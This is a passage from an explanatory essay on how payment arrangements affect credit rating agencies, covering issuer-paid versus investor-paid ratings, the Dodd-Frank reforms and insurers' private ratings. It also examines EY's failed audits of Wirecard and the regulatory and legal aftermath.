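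For four years, the two agencies rated the same bonds but charged different people. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares their ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose to the same level as Moody's. A change in the economy cannot easily explain this, because it should also have affected Moody's ratings of the same bonds.

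S&P's ratings rose by about 20% of a rating category on average, equivalent to raising one bond in five by a full category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this cut the issuer's interest rate by about 0.1 percentage points, saving $51,000 a year at 1974 prices. Ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought S&P higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating.

Higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate. S&P may have been too strict before 1974, and it may have learned more once issuers were its clients, since agencies consider a company's private information only if the company pays. But better information should have lowered some ratings and raised others, and it does not explain why ratings rose only where S&P or the issuer had more at stake. The study is therefore good evidence that who pays affects ratings. It also suggests that the effect was small in this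 market, since a fifth of a category is far less than the fall of most AAA subprime securities to junk.

### A rival that investors paid

Egan-Jones, a small American agency, sold its ratings to investors. Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality…*, studied what happened to S&P's ratings of 588 companies when Egan-Jones also began covering them between 1999 and 2011.

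Xia measured credit risk independently of the rating agencies, using a standard model that estimates a company's chance of default from its debts and the level and volatility of its share price. S&P's ratings followed this measure only weakly before Egan-Jones arrived. Afterwards they were three times as responsive to it, according to the CFA Institute's digest (2014) of the paper. Share prices also fell more sharply when S&P downgraded a company, which suggests that its downgrades gave investors more new information.

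S&P seems to have reacted only where Egan-Jones gave the lower rating. In the reputation inequality, a stricter public rating from a rival raises the chance of exposure, because if the company defaults, everyone can see that one agency warned of it and the other did not. However, Egan-Jones chose which companies to cover and may have favoured those that were starting to deteriorate. S&P might have downgraded some of them even without a rival.

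### More competition for issuers

Before and after 2008, many politicians and regulators hoped that more competition would improve ratings. Becker and Milbourn tested this using the growth of Fitch, which issuers pay. In the median industry, Fitch produced fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third in 2007, but its share grew much faster in some industries than in others. They examined whether Moody's and S&P changed their ratings more in the industries where Fitch's share rose more.

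It found three changes for the worse:

- **Higher ratings.** When Fitch's share of an industry's ratings was 14 percentage points larger, about one company in five had a rating one notch higher. (A notch is the smallest step on the scale, such as from A− to A.) The estimate fell to one in nine when the study followed the same companies over time and adjusted for their finances.
- **A weaker link with bond prices.** Ratings explained less of the difference between the interest rates that investors demanded on different bonds.
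- **Worse prediction of default.** Where Fitch's share was low, companies with junk ratings were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those with investment-grade ratings. Where its share was high, they were only 2.2 times as likely.

Becker and Milbourn favor the explanation that a good reputation is worth protecting only if it brings future profits, which competition reduces. Rating shopping is a less likely cause because Moody's and S&P have a policy of rating almost every corporate bond.

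Fitch might also have grown fastest in industries where ratings were getting worse for some other reason. Becker and Milbourn tried to rule this out by predicting Fitch's later growth from its market share in 1995, before most of the changes they studied, and still found the effect. But Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, adjusted differently for unobserved differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings. The evidence that competition inflated corporate ratings is disputed. Becker and Milbourn also mention a study that found the opposite effect in insurance, where ratings became more informative when S&P began competing with A.M. Best, until then the only agency rating insurers.

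If Xia's findings and those of Becker and Milbourn are both right, a new rival's effect depends on whether it has to please issuers or investors. Fitch could win business by rating issuers more generously, whereas Egan-Jones had to tell investors something S&P had not.

### Problems with investor fees

Having investors pay for all ratings would still leave the old problem of free-riding. In *The Economics of Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies*, Bongaerts (2019) built a mathematical model of a market with both issuer-paid and investor-paid agencies. The investor-paid agency produces more accurate ratings but cannot take over the market, partly because other investors benefit from its work without paying. In the model, its presence even makes society worse off, because two agencies spend money investigating the same borrowers.

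An agency can limit free-riding by keeping its ratings private, but then the public loses access to them. China is facing this choice after several top-rated companies defaulted. Caixin Global's *China’s Scandal-Hit Credit Ratings Industry Seeks a New Beginning* (2025) reports that Chinese agencies, which have mostly charged issuers, are trying out fees for investors. Short summaries will stay free, but full analyses will probably be available only to those who pay.

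Investors do not always want strict ratings either. An investor who already owns a bond may dislike a downgrade because it lowers the bond's price. An insurer or bank whose rules penalise low ratings may want risky bonds that pay high interest but carry good ratings. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields, which would suit such clients.

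Direct comparisons of accuracy do not clearly favour either issuer-paid or investor-paid ratings. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, compared Egan-Jones, which investors pay, with three issuer-paid agencies. S&P's ratings were stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones's, while Fitch's were more lenient and no more accurate. This does not contradict Xia, because an agency can make a rival more careful without being more accurate than that rival. Scrutiny from Egan-Jones may even partly explain S&P's accuracy.

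The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) defends issuer fees on the ground that better-rated securities defaulted less often over ten years, even among mortgage securities and CDOs. This is a low standard, because an agency that raised every rating by three notches would still rank the securities correctly. A regulator who used those inflated ratings to set a bank's capital requirement would set it too low.

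### What the Dodd-Frank Act tried

Congress responded to the financial crisis with the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010. The Act left issuers paying for ratings but tried to change the agencies' behaviour in other ways.

**Liability as experts.** Under the Securities Act of 1933, an accountant or other expert whose opinion appears in the official filing for a new security can owe investors damages if the opinion is wrong and the expert did not investigate properly. The filing may quote the expert only with the expert's written consent. An SEC rule had exempted the recognised rating agencies from this liability, but Dodd-Frank repealed the exemption with immediate effect.

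The large agencies responded by refusing consent. Most companies selling ordinary bonds could leave the rating out of the filing. But SEC rules required sellers of asset-backed securities, such as bonds backed by car loans, to disclose any rating on which the sale depended. Without the agencies' consent, these sellers could not lawfully sell to the public, and their market was close to a halt. On July 22, the day after President Obama signed the Act, SEC staff told Ford's lending arm that they would not recommend action against it for omitting the ratings. The concession was meant to last six months, but in November the staff extended it indefinitely. The agencies avoided the new liability and published their ratings elsewhere, where investors continued to use them.

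Rating agencies could refuse to appear in filings and still keep their customers, because investors and other regulations still required ratings. Audit firms could not have done the same, because a company's filing is incomplete without an auditor's signed opinion, and a firm that will not accept liability cannot sell one.

The Dodd-Frank Act told federal agencies to remove ratings from their rules and use other measures of credit risk. This was meant to weaken what Frank Partnoy calls the regulatory licence, the value that ratings have because regulations rely on them. Bank regulators and the SEC largely complied over the following years. The SEC dropped ratings from its capital rule for brokers, which had introduced official recognition of rating agencies in 1975. But the order applied only to federal rules, and American states regulate insurance under rules that still depend on ratings.

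Senator Al Franken proposed that a board, with investors in the majority, should pick the agency that gave each new structured security its first rating. Issuers would still have paid, but they could not have rewarded a lenient agency by choosing it for more first ratings. They could have bought additional ratings from any agency. Opponents argued that agencies with guaranteed work would have less reason to compete on quality, and that investors might treat the board's choice as a government endorsement. The Senate approved the amendment by 64 votes to 35 in May 2010. In the final Act, Congress instead ordered the SEC to study the idea and then adopt an assignment system unless it found a better alternative. SEC staff published the study in December 2012 without backing any particular system. The SEC held a public discussion the next year but never created the board.

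Other parts of the Act did take effect, making it easier for investors to sue agencies and increasing the SEC's power to penalise them. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015), in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank act on credit ratings*, found that corporate bond ratings then became lower but not more accurate. The agencies gave more false warnings, meaning low grades for companies that did not go on to default, and their downgrades became less informative.

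Dimitrov and colleagues explain this with a model of reputation by the economist Stephen Morris. In his model, when investors suspect that an agency favours issuers, even an honest high rating looks biased, so the agency has a reason to give a lower rating than the evidence supports. Investors then learn less from a low rating, because the agency may only be protecting its reputation. The effects were strongest in industries where Fitch had a small share, which fits Becker and Milbourn's view that Moody's and S&P had more reputation to protect there.

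The Act also coincided with an economic recovery, when fewer companies default and more low ratings therefore look like false warnings. The result depends on how well the study adjusted for this. If the agencies did become too strict, it hurt companies. *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk* (Arthur and Rabarison, 2021) found that companies with low ratings borrowed and invested less after the Act than similar companies with no rating.

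### Private ratings at American insurers

Life insurers may have to pay claims decades after collecting premiums, so state regulators require them to hold capital against investment losses. An insurer must set aside about $1.5 million for a $100 million bond rated BBB, and more than twice that if the bond is rated one grade lower, where junk begins.

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators write common rules, has its own staff of credit analysts. But if a bond has a rating from an officially recognised agency, the NAIC has generally had to accept it, even if it is a "private letter rating", which the agency discloses only to the issuer or a few investors.

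Private ratings spread with private credit, meaning loans that investment funds and other lenders make directly to companies. By the end of 2025, life insurers held about $481 billion of privately rated assets, according to The Royal Gazette's *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds* (2026). That was around 12% of their rated credit investments, up from less than 2% in 2018. Most of the ratings came from Egan-Jones, Kroll Bond Rating Agency (KBRA) and Morningstar DBRS. Specialised agencies rated about 7,000 private securities in 2023, up from about 2,000 in 2019, according to International Monetary Fund figures cited by Institutional Investor. The three largest agencies rated about 1,000 in each of those years.

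Borrowers and insurers have a legitimate reason to want private ratings, since a public one might reveal a private company's finances. But if secrecy were the only reason, a change in capital rules should not have affected demand. Drexler and Polacek (2026) tested this in *Market Knows Best*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago study, using a change in insurers' capital rules. Until 2021, the rules sorted bonds into six broad classes, so an AAA bond needed the same capital as one rated A−. A reform proposed in 2017 replaced these classes with 20 grades, which made each notch more valuable. Insurers whose existing investments would need the most extra capital under the new system then increased their use of private ratings more than other insurers did.

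Drexler and Polacek describe private ratings as paid for by investors. In 1974, S&P's ratings had been lower when investors paid. But an insurer that pays for a private rating gains from a high one, because it reduces the capital the insurer must hold. Policyholders bear much of the risk, and they neither choose the agency nor see the rating.

At some insurers, the investor and the seller are also hard to separate. Private equity firms, which buy and manage companies, have acquired many life insurers and often arrange loans for those insurers to buy. *The transformation of the life insurance industry* (Aquilina, Garavito and colleagues, 2025) found that these insurers relied on private ratings for 23% of their investments in late 2024, compared with 8% at other insurers. They also held more assets issued by related companies, 14% against 8%. The paper, which the Bank for International Settlements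 published but not as its official position, warns that outsiders cannot check private ratings, that secrecy makes rating shopping easier, and that smaller agencies may have a commercial incentive to give generous ratings.

### How inflated are private ratings?

NAIC analysts compared their own ratings of 109 securities with the private ratings those securities later received. The private ratings were 2.74 notches higher on average, The DESK's *Ratings agencies spar in private ratings legitimacy debacle* reports. The gap was 3.01 notches for small agencies and 1.9 for large ones, and in 17 cases the private rating moved a security from junk to investment grade. The analysts warned that insurers relying on these ratings could end up with too little capital, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Private Asset Graders Might Be Easy Graders* (2024).

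The 109 securities were probably not typical, because an insurer has more reason to seek another rating when the NAIC has graded a security poorly. The average gap across all private ratings could therefore be much smaller. The comparison also cannot show whether the agencies were too lenient or the NAIC's analysts too strict, because it does not check either group's ratings against what happened to the borrowers.

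The rating industry objected, and its members criticized each other. Fitch used the NAIC's figures in a report warning about smaller agencies. KBRA replied that Fitch was trying to break into the private credit market. In May 2025 the NAIC (2025) removed its report for "further editorial work", explaining that people could misconstrue or misuse its information. By June 2026 it had not published a new version.

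Two later studies looked at actual losses. According to The Royal Gazette, the first, by Xuelin Li, Sangmin Oh and Giacomo Ricciardi of Columbia Business School, covered more than $4 trillion of insurers' assets. Privately rated assets were about twice as likely to suffer a credit loss as publicly rated ones with the same grade, which is equivalent to inflating their ratings by two to three notches. If the ratings had matched the losses, insurers would have needed about $4.5 billion more capital, spread over many firms. That is less than 1% of the value of their privately rated assets. But the losses came from fairly good years and, judging by 2008, ratings errors can do far more damage in a bad one.

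KBRA and Morningstar replied that they use the same standards for private and public ratings and that both kinds have performed well. Morningstar also called the study's conclusions "severely flawed" and complained that it grouped all agencies together. That complaint is fair, because the data did not identify which agency had rated the assets that suffered losses, so a careful agency could share the blame for a lenient one. Egan-Jones declined to comment. KBRA's *Private Credit: Much Ado About Nothing* (2026) is a longer reply to the Columbia paper.

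In the second study, Drexler and Polacek found that from 2020 to 2025, privately rated bonds had a default rate about half a percentage point higher than comparable bonds with public ratings, equivalent to one notch of rating inflation. Among investment-grade bonds the difference was 1.3 points, or three notches. Insurers also earned 1.26 percentage points more interest on privately rated bonds, but Drexler and Polacek found that a substantial part of this was compensation for holding bonds that are hard to sell, rather than for hidden default risk. An estimate of rating inflation based on interest rates alone would therefore be too high.

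Two studies using different methods, both based on defaults or losses, found that private ratings were inflated, as did the NAIC's smaller comparison. Private ratings are therefore probably one to three notches too generous on average. Neither study establishes how much each agency contributed to the inflation.

### Regulators take back some of the judgement

Some buyers have voluntarily become more cautious. In Alternative Credit Investor's *Insurers and private credit* (2025), an executive at the investment firm SLC Management said that some insurers refuse to use smaller agencies, and some fund managers now obtain two ratings. Large agencies therefore gain business from their reputation, but this does not restrain insurers that prefer a lenient rating.

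The NAIC has also tightened its rules. Since 2022, insurers have had to file a report explaining each private rating, and since 2024 a security without this report can be treated as if it were rated CCC, well below investment grade. Enforcement has been uneven. NAIC (2025) committee papers mention "a very large number" of private ratings that lacked the required report at the end of the previous year. They propose a 90-day deadline, after which a security without the report would lose its exemption from review by the NAIC's own analysts.

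A stronger measure lets those analysts challenge an agency's rating. Mondaq's *NAIC Committee Adopts New Procedures Allowing Discretion on Rated Securities* describes the procedure, which a committee approved in August 2024. If the analysts conclude that a rating is too optimistic, they can stop the insurer from using it to set its capital. They may compare the security with similar ones that other agencies rated, or check whether its interest rate looks too high for its grade. According to KBRA, the power was due to begin in January 2026 but started late. NAIC minutes from that summer record it as operational. The NAIC is also designing a regular test of the agencies themselves and may bar those with persistent problems.

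The US Treasury also announced consultations with insurance regulators about private ratings, and Scope Ratings (2026), a European agency, sent press coverage of the dispute to the EU's markets regulator in response to a call for evidence. The SEC had acted against Egan-Jones before the recent growth in private ratings attracted attention. In 2013 it barred the agency for 18 months from issuing officially recognised ratings of asset-backed and government securities, over misstatements about its experience. In 2022, Egan-Jones and its founder settled charges that they had broken conflict-of-interest rules.

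In September 2026 the NAIC cited its new power to challenge ratings in a letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, who doubted that state regulators could keep up with private credit. Claims Journal's *Insurance Regulators Defend State-Led Model in Reply to Warren* (2026) reports that her concern followed a federal investigation of insurers controlled by Mark Walter, the head of the investment firm Guggenheim Partners. The insurers had disclosed that they should have labelled more than $20 billion of loans as dealings with related companies. Marc Rowan, whose firm Apollo helped bring private credit into life insurance, criticised Delaware's regulators for missing the error. He also warned that states may loosen their rules to attract insurers, which would give regulators much the same reason to be lenient as a rating agency has when it competes for clients.

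## EY and Wirecard, 2009–2026

Wirecard, a payments company near Munich, was worth €24 billion at its peak in 2018 and belonged to the DAX 30, the index of Germany's largest listed companies. EY became its auditor in 2009 and gave its accounts a clean opinion for almost a decade. On June 22, 2020, Wirecard announced that €1.9 billion it had claimed to hold in trustee accounts was missing, and three days later it filed for insolvency.

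EY could lose Wirecard as a paying client. Germany's financial regulator did not face that risk, but it also believed the company over its critics. The case is therefore a useful test of how much an overseer's deference to a company depends on being hired and paid by it.

### Profits that never reached Wirecard's own accounts

When a customer pays by card, a licensed firm called an acquirer collects the money and passes it to the merchant, minus a fee. Wirecard was an acquirer. It said that where it had no licence, it referred merchants to partner firms in Asia, which processed the payments and shared the fees. It called this business "third-party acquiring".

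KPMG's *Report Concerning the Independent Special Investigation* (2020) describes how the accounting worked. Wirecard recorded the merchants' fees as revenue and the partners' commissions as a cost, so the partners owed it the difference. Wirecard had also promised to cover the partners' losses, such as fines from the card networks. As security for that promise, most of the money supposedly went into accounts held by a trustee in Singapore, about €1 billion between 2016 and 2018. Only €85 million reached Wirecard companies' accounts at Wirecard's own bank in that period.

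Using internal spreadsheets, the Financial Times reported in 2019 that three partner companies had supplied 95% of Wirecard's operating profit (before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation) in 2016. One of them brought in €173 million of profit on €4.2 billion of payments, or about 4%. Wirecard earned about 0.2% on the rest of the €62 billion it processed that year.

Wirecard's insolvency administrator later found that the partner business had probably never existed, according to The Irish Times' *EY audit failings on Wirecard laid bare in ‘dynamite’ report*. Markus Braun, the former chief executive, says it existed, and the criminal court trying him has not yet given its verdict.

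### Confirming a bank balance

Auditors have a routine way of checking that a client's money exists:

1. The auditor decides which balances to check and what the bank must confirm, such as the amount and who owns it.
2. With the client's permission, the auditor writes to the bank directly, at an address it has found for itself.
3. The department of the bank that handles such requests replies directly to the auditor.
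4. The auditor compares the reply with the client's books. If anything looks doubtful, it also reads the account statements to see where the money came from.

The procedure keeps the client from writing or altering the answer. The auditing blog Ciferi notes that the international standard requires auditors to control the request and choose the right party to confirm the balance.

Wirecard claimed to have up to €1 billion at the Singapore bank OCBC. From 2016 to 2018, EY did not ask OCBC whether it held the money, according to The Irish Times' *EY failed to ask for Wirecard bank statements for three years*. EY relied instead on documents and screenshots from a trustee and from Wirecard. A source later said that Wirecard had no banking relationship with OCBC and that the trustee had no escrow account there, PYMNTS reported. If so, EY could have exposed the fraud years earlier by writing to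 the bank.

EY has said that Singapore's bank secrecy laws required it to rely on the trustee. Christian Orth, the partner responsible for audit quality at EY Germany, also said that using the trustees' information complied with auditing rules, according to Accounting Today's *Wirecard ‘criminals’ duped us, says EY auditor*. The accounts were supposedly in the trustee's name, so the bank might well have refused to discuss them with Wirecard's auditor. But the trustee could presumably have given the bank permission to answer. If the trustee had refused, EY would have had a reason to doubt it and could have qualified its opinion, meaning signed with a stated reservation.

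EY came close to discovering the problem in early 2016, according to The Irish Times' *EY came close to uncovering Wirecard fraud in 2016* (2023). It wrote to the trustee, Citadelle, to confirm balances of hundreds of millions of euros. The trustee's first answer sent Wirecard's managers scrambling for an explanation, and the trustee then told EY that it did hold the cash. Because the trustee had changed its answer, its confirmation was a weak substitute for one from a bank.

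### Letters that agreed with one another

In October 2019, after more articles in the Financial Times, Wirecard's supervisory board hired KPMG to investigate. (In a German company, this board oversees the managers but does not run the business.) KPMG worked until April 2020 and asked for evidence of every step from the merchant to the bank. For 2016 to 2018, it received the following:

| What had to be true | Evidence | Who supplied it |
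|---|---|---|
| The merchants existed | No contracts with them, and no list of their real names | Nobody |
| They processed the reported payments | Screenshots and minutes of quarterly meetings, but no transaction data | Partners and Wirecard |
| The partners owed Wirecard its share | Quarterly statements and confirmations of the balance | Partners |
| The partners paid that share | Letters giving the total held in escrow | Trustee |
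| A bank held the money | No bank statements or confirmations | Nobody |

Wirecard's bookkeeping made the evidence look stronger than it was. KPMG found that Wirecard had recorded the escrow money in lump sums based on the trustee's letters, so the books were almost certain to match the letters. For example, suppose a partner reports that it owes Wirecard €30 million for the quarter, and the trustee then writes that the escrow balance has risen from €300 million to €330 million. Wirecard enters the new balance in its books and treats the debt as paid. The auditor finds that both letters match the books, although nobody has seen a payment.

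By the time KPMG asked questions, the original trustee had resigned and no longer answered Wirecard's inquiries. Wirecard said that a new trustee, an Asian law firm, had moved the money to two other banks in December 2019. Statements from those banks mentioned neither Wirecard nor its subsidiaries. In March 2020 KPMG's investigators visited the banks, and a branch employee at one bank told them that the money belonged to Wirecard. Less than two weeks later, EY received bank confirmations that said the same.

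KPMG did not accept these as proof. It wanted confirmations from the bank departments that handle such requests, but Wirecard's side said the pandemic had delayed them. In mid-June, EY told the regulator that it had received false confirmations for €1.9 billion, and on June 29 it formally refused to approve the 2019 accounts. Auditors can guard against forged bank letters by insisting, as KPMG did, on confirmation from the right department.

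KPMG also received more than 200 million transaction records for December 2019. Their totals matched the partners' statements to within 0.017%. KPMG had not finished analysing the records but had found no significant sign that they were fake. If the administrator is right that the business did not exist, the match shows that such a comparison proves little when one party could have prepared both sets of figures.

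KPMG concluded that it could not confirm whether the partner revenue for 2016 to 2018 existed, but Wirecard presented this as good news. Wirecard's *KPMG delivers report on special investigation* (2020) announced that KPMG had found no incriminating evidence of false accounting. Five days later, its *Key aspects of the KPMG report on the independent special review* (2020) insisted that the revenue had been verified "in the sense of an audit of annual accounts". Wirecard was answering KPMG's doubts about the evidence behind EY's audits by appealing to the standard of those same audits.

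EY saw a draft of KPMG's report the day before publication and understood its importance. According to ZDNet's *Auditor warned Wirecard KPMG report needed ‘context’ ahead of accounts scandal*, EY warned Wirecard that KPMG could not account for about half of the company's revenue and all of its operating profit.

KPMG stressed that it applied stricter standards than an ordinary audit requires, so its report does not establish that EY broke the rules. A separate investigation examined whether EY had done so.

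### The Wambach report

The Bundestag, Germany's parliament, set up a committee of inquiry and appointed Martin Wambach, a partner at the accounting firm Rödl & Partner, to examine EY's work. His team went through 90 gigabytes of EY's data, including working papers and 40,000 e-mails. His report was secret, and Germany's highest civil court rejected the committee's attempt to publish it in full, according to City AM's *German MPs fail in bid to publish ‘dynamite’ report*, but the press obtained its main findings.

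Wambach found serious shortcomings in EY's audits for 2014 to 2016. EY had missed signs of possible fraud, not fully followed professional guidelines, and relied on executives' spoken assurances on important questions. Going Concern's *German Investigator Can Confidently Prove EY Was Unbelievably Bad At Auditing Wirecard* reports that Wambach listed about 11 occasions when EY failed to take steps that could have uncovered the fraud.

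In the 2018 audit, EY checked the partner revenue only through letters from the partners and the trustee, and it missed inconsistencies in the letters. It also did not fully examine the payment systems of two partners, Senjo and Al Alam. Wambach noted that Wirecard had not told investors that the partner revenue never brought cash into the company.

The committee also found EY largely responsible for the accounting method that counted the merchants' whole fees as Wirecard's revenue. According to the committee's conclusions, which European Investors quotes in English, EY had written a paper describing the partner business and proposing the method, and should have checked how the business worked in practice. EY's role resembles Andersen's work on Enron's Raptors.

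### What EY was warned about

Wirecard's critics had raised suspicions of money laundering since 2008 and of false accounting since 2015. In 2016 Zatarra Research, run by short sellers, published a report alleging fraud, money laundering and illegal gambling. Short sellers borrow shares, sell them and profit if they can buy them back for less, so Zatarra had reason to look for bad news and to exaggerate it.

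EY had doubts of its own. In 2016 its forensic team, which investigates fraud, began an investigation called "Project Ring" into Wirecard's purchases of companies in India. The team stopped in 2018 without finishing. heise online's *Wirecard scandal* reports that EY also wrote to Wirecard on March 16 and 29, 2017, saying the company had not adequately proved some of its revenue from 2015 and 2016. EY threatened to qualify its audit opinion, but issued a clean one on April 5.

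A court judgment reproduced by WPK Magazin (2026) records that Wambach could not understand how EY could approve the 2016 accounts without reservation. Wirecard may have supplied documents during that last week that satisfied the auditors. If it did not, EY had seen a serious problem and failed to tell the public.

The next major warning came on January 30, 2019, when the Financial Times reported that Wirecard's Singapore office had backdated contracts and inflated revenue. On February 6, an anonymous whistleblower sent EY's Hubert Barth a package of similar allegations. Orth told the committee that EY responded by nearly doubling its audit hours, with forensic specialists accounting for almost a quarter of the total (Deutscher Bundestag, *Stenografisches Protokoll der 31. Sitzung*, 2021). The specialists reviewed e-mails and interviewed staff and executives, including Jan Marsalek, the chief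 operating officer, who fled Germany after the collapse.

The auditors found evidence of misconduct by local managers and had Wirecard correct about €10 million in its accounts. They found nothing against its executives in Germany and again gave a clean opinion, but added a paragraph about the Singapore allegations. Orth called that paragraph a warning to the public.

EY did extra work in response to the whistleblower, but spent it on allegations about software deals in Singapore, while accepting letters as proof of trustee balances that would grow to €1.9 billion. It had also learned that Wirecard's executives had known of the allegations since May 2018 and had hidden them from the auditors and the supervisory board, which should have made EY less willing to take their word on every other subject.

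### The regulator and the investors

In February 2019 the financial regulator BaFin banned short selling of Wirecard's shares. It also filed criminal complaints against Financial Times journalists. BaFin had reacted similarly to Zatarra's report, by investigating its authors, according to Landgraf in the weekly *Jungle World*.

According to FDP, Linke und Grüne's *Sondervotum* (2021), a draft report by three opposition parties, the story behind the ban came from Wirecard. The company claimed that Financial Times staff had offered Bloomberg a bribe to join in criticizing Wirecard, and that Bloomberg wanted €6 million from Wirecard to refuse the bribe. The main witnesses were Marsalek and a British drug dealer convicted of money laundering. Munich's prosecutors passed the story to BaFin without checking it. The three parties call the ban unlawful and the story invented.

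Politics affected how the blame was divided. BaFin answered to the finance minister, Olaf Scholz, who was running for chancellor that year, so the opposition had an interest in stressing BaFin's failures. Cansel Kiziltepe, a member of Scholz's party who defended him, stressed EY's failures instead, telling reporters that the firm "could and should have noticed" the fraud, according to the Daily Herald.

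ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, also found fault with the German authorities in its *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020). Between 2016 and 2018, the panel that examined German companies' accounts overlooked warnings in the international press and did not select Wirecard for examination. The panel and BaFin did not extend their later examination to the partner business until October 2019, although serious allegations about it had appeared early that year. Some employees on BaFin's market-abuse team had traded in Wirecard securities.

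ESMA found no evidence that the ministry overseeing BaFin had influenced BaFin's handling of the case, and it raised no concerns about the panel's independence from Wirecard or EY. The authorities' failures therefore need another explanation. The three opposition parties blame defensiveness towards foreign critics and a desire for a German technology champion.

Each group also drew confidence from the others. Orth told the committee that the ban, the prosecutors' investigation of short sellers and the favourable views of bank analysts and rating agencies had all probably influenced the auditors. EY had discussed its response with the audit regulator, APAS, by telephone on February 13 and came away believing it was on the right track. Investors relied on the audits. Wirecard raised several billion euros after the ban, according to Landgraf. Akshay Naheta, who led an investment in Wirecard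 by the Japanese company SoftBank in 2019, later wrote that he was "totally baffled" by EY's lack of competence.

An auditor that treats a regulator's support of a company as evidence may be counting its own opinion twice, because the audited accounts have probably reassured the regulator.

### What outsiders could check

The Financial Times had no right to see Wirecard's books or ask its bank for information. But it had leaked documents listing 34 customers of one of Wirecard's partners, and it tried to contact them. Eight had closed down before their names appeared beside payments in 2017, and another 15 said they had never heard of the partner.

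Wirecard replied that the names were labels for groups of customers, each containing hundreds of genuine merchants, and that it had kept old labels to save the trouble of changing them. Outsiders could not easily disprove this. KPMG repeated part of the newspaper's check and found that seven of the eight companies might have been closed or inactive. It then asked Wirecard for a list of the merchants the labels covered from 2016 to 2018, but Wirecard did not provide one.

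The journalists' main advantage was that they asked people with no reason to protect Wirecard. EY could have done the same and gone further, because it could insist on evidence and refuse to sign without it. Even without a leak, it could see that one partner was about 18 times as profitable per euro of payments as the rest of the business. It could also have tried to check the bank accounts, which the journalists could not do.

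### How much did the fee matter?

The 2017 audit opinion is the best evidence that EY gave way to Wirecard, but nobody has shown that it did so to keep the fee. Wirecard also paid KPMG for its investigation, yet KPMG refused to confirm that the revenue existed, which is evidence that payment alone was not enough to make a firm defer.

However, KPMG's position differed from EY's in several other ways, any of which could have made it more willing to doubt Wirecard. The supervisory board had hired KPMG, and the people under suspicion were Wirecard's executives. KPMG's only task was to test specific allegations, and it had no yearly audit to lose if its report disappointed the client. It also had no earlier opinions on Wirecard to defend, while EY would have had to question accounts it had approved for years.

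EY says that it was the victim of an elaborate deception and that its auditors worked professionally and in good faith. Orth said that criminals had deceived everyone. There was certainly some deception. Stephan von Erffa, Wirecard's former head of accounting, has admitted forging documents that KPMG and EY received in early 2020, according to The Irish Times' *Wirecard's former top accountant admits forging documents* (2022). The documents concerned a €50 million payment supposedly made from one of the escrow accounts in 2018.

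But a forgery shown to EY in 2020 cannot explain why EY had not written to OCBC in the three previous audits. Markus Födisch, the judge presiding over the criminal trial, said in court that EY could have acted differently and that the affair would then have come to light more than a year earlier. EY's main failure seems to have been not checking directly with the bank, and the deception worked partly because EY accepted evidence that was easy to forge.

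### The fine, the ban and the liability cap

In 2023 APAS, Germany's counterpart to the American PCAOB, fined EY €500,000 and banned it for two years from taking on new listed audit clients. EY appealed but dropped the appeal in 2024. It said it disagreed with some of the findings but wanted to end the proceedings.

People with direct knowledge of the investigation told the Financial Times that APAS considered the audits at least negligent, and in some cases grossly negligent, but did not establish criminal intent. The Irish Times, which carried the story, reported that this came as a relief inside EY. German law capped EY's civil liability at €4 million unless it had acted with intent, and an auditor who knowingly approves false accounts can go to prison for up to three years.

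In late 2020, before reaching its conclusion, APAS told Munich prosecutors it had found signs of possibly criminal conduct, and they opened investigations of current and former EY partners. The investigations were still under way in 2024. APAS's conclusion does not bind the prosecutors or the civil courts, which could still find intent.

The cap gives auditors much more reason to report what they find than to look for it. At the odds in the earlier example of a skimped audit, a careless auditor has a 0.5% chance of paying the fine and the full €4 million, an expected cost of €22,500. A thorough investigation of a company like Wirecard would cost far more. But an auditor who knows the accounts are false faces unlimited damages and prison.

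The loss of business was probably a stronger deterrent. EY lost a significant share of the market for auditing Germany's largest companies in the four years after the collapse, as the reputation argument predicts. The ban makes it hard to tell how much of that loss was the clients' own choice.

### The investors' lawsuits

Wirecard's shareholders have little hope of recovering their losses from the company. About 50,000 of them claimed some €8.5 billion from its estate, which had about €650 million (Fiedler 2025, *BGH*). In November 2025 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, ruled that these claims rank behind those of ordinary creditors. EY is therefore the most obvious defendant still able to pay.

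Thousands of investors sought damages from EY through a model case, in which a court settles common questions once for everybody. On February 28, 2025, the Bavarian Supreme Court excluded the claims against EY from that case. Heuking's *Auditor liability in the Wirecard case* (2025) explains that an older version of the law on model cases still governed the proceedings, and that it covered claims over false information given to the capital market. The court held that an auditor gives its opinion to the company, and that the company is responsible for publishing it and so informing the market.

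Abendzeitung's *Wirecard-Skandal* (2026) reports that the Federal Court of Justice upheld the decision in October 2026. Neither court judged the quality of EY's audits. Still, the reasoning fits awkwardly with the economic case for auditing, in which an audit opinion exists to reassure outsiders. A new version of the law, in force since July 2024, expressly covers audit opinions, but it did not apply to the model case, which was already under way.

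Investors can still sue EY individually, and the Federal Court's decision may speed up their lawsuits. Lower courts had suspended many of these to wait for the model case, and the investors' lawyers now want to resume them, according to *BGH beendet Musterverfahren gegen EY im Fall Wirecard* (2026). The Federal Court had already ruled that a lawsuit against EY by a bank that had lent to Wirecard should not have been suspended, as Glade Michel Wirtz's *Anwendungsbereich KapMuG* (2026) explains. But each investor must now prove a case that the model proceedings might have settled for all of them.

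### The administrator's claim and the criminal trial

Wirecard's insolvency administrator is seeking €1.5 billion from EY on behalf of the company's estate. If the €4 million cap applies, he could recover less than 0.3% of that sum, so the case may depend on whether he can prove intent.

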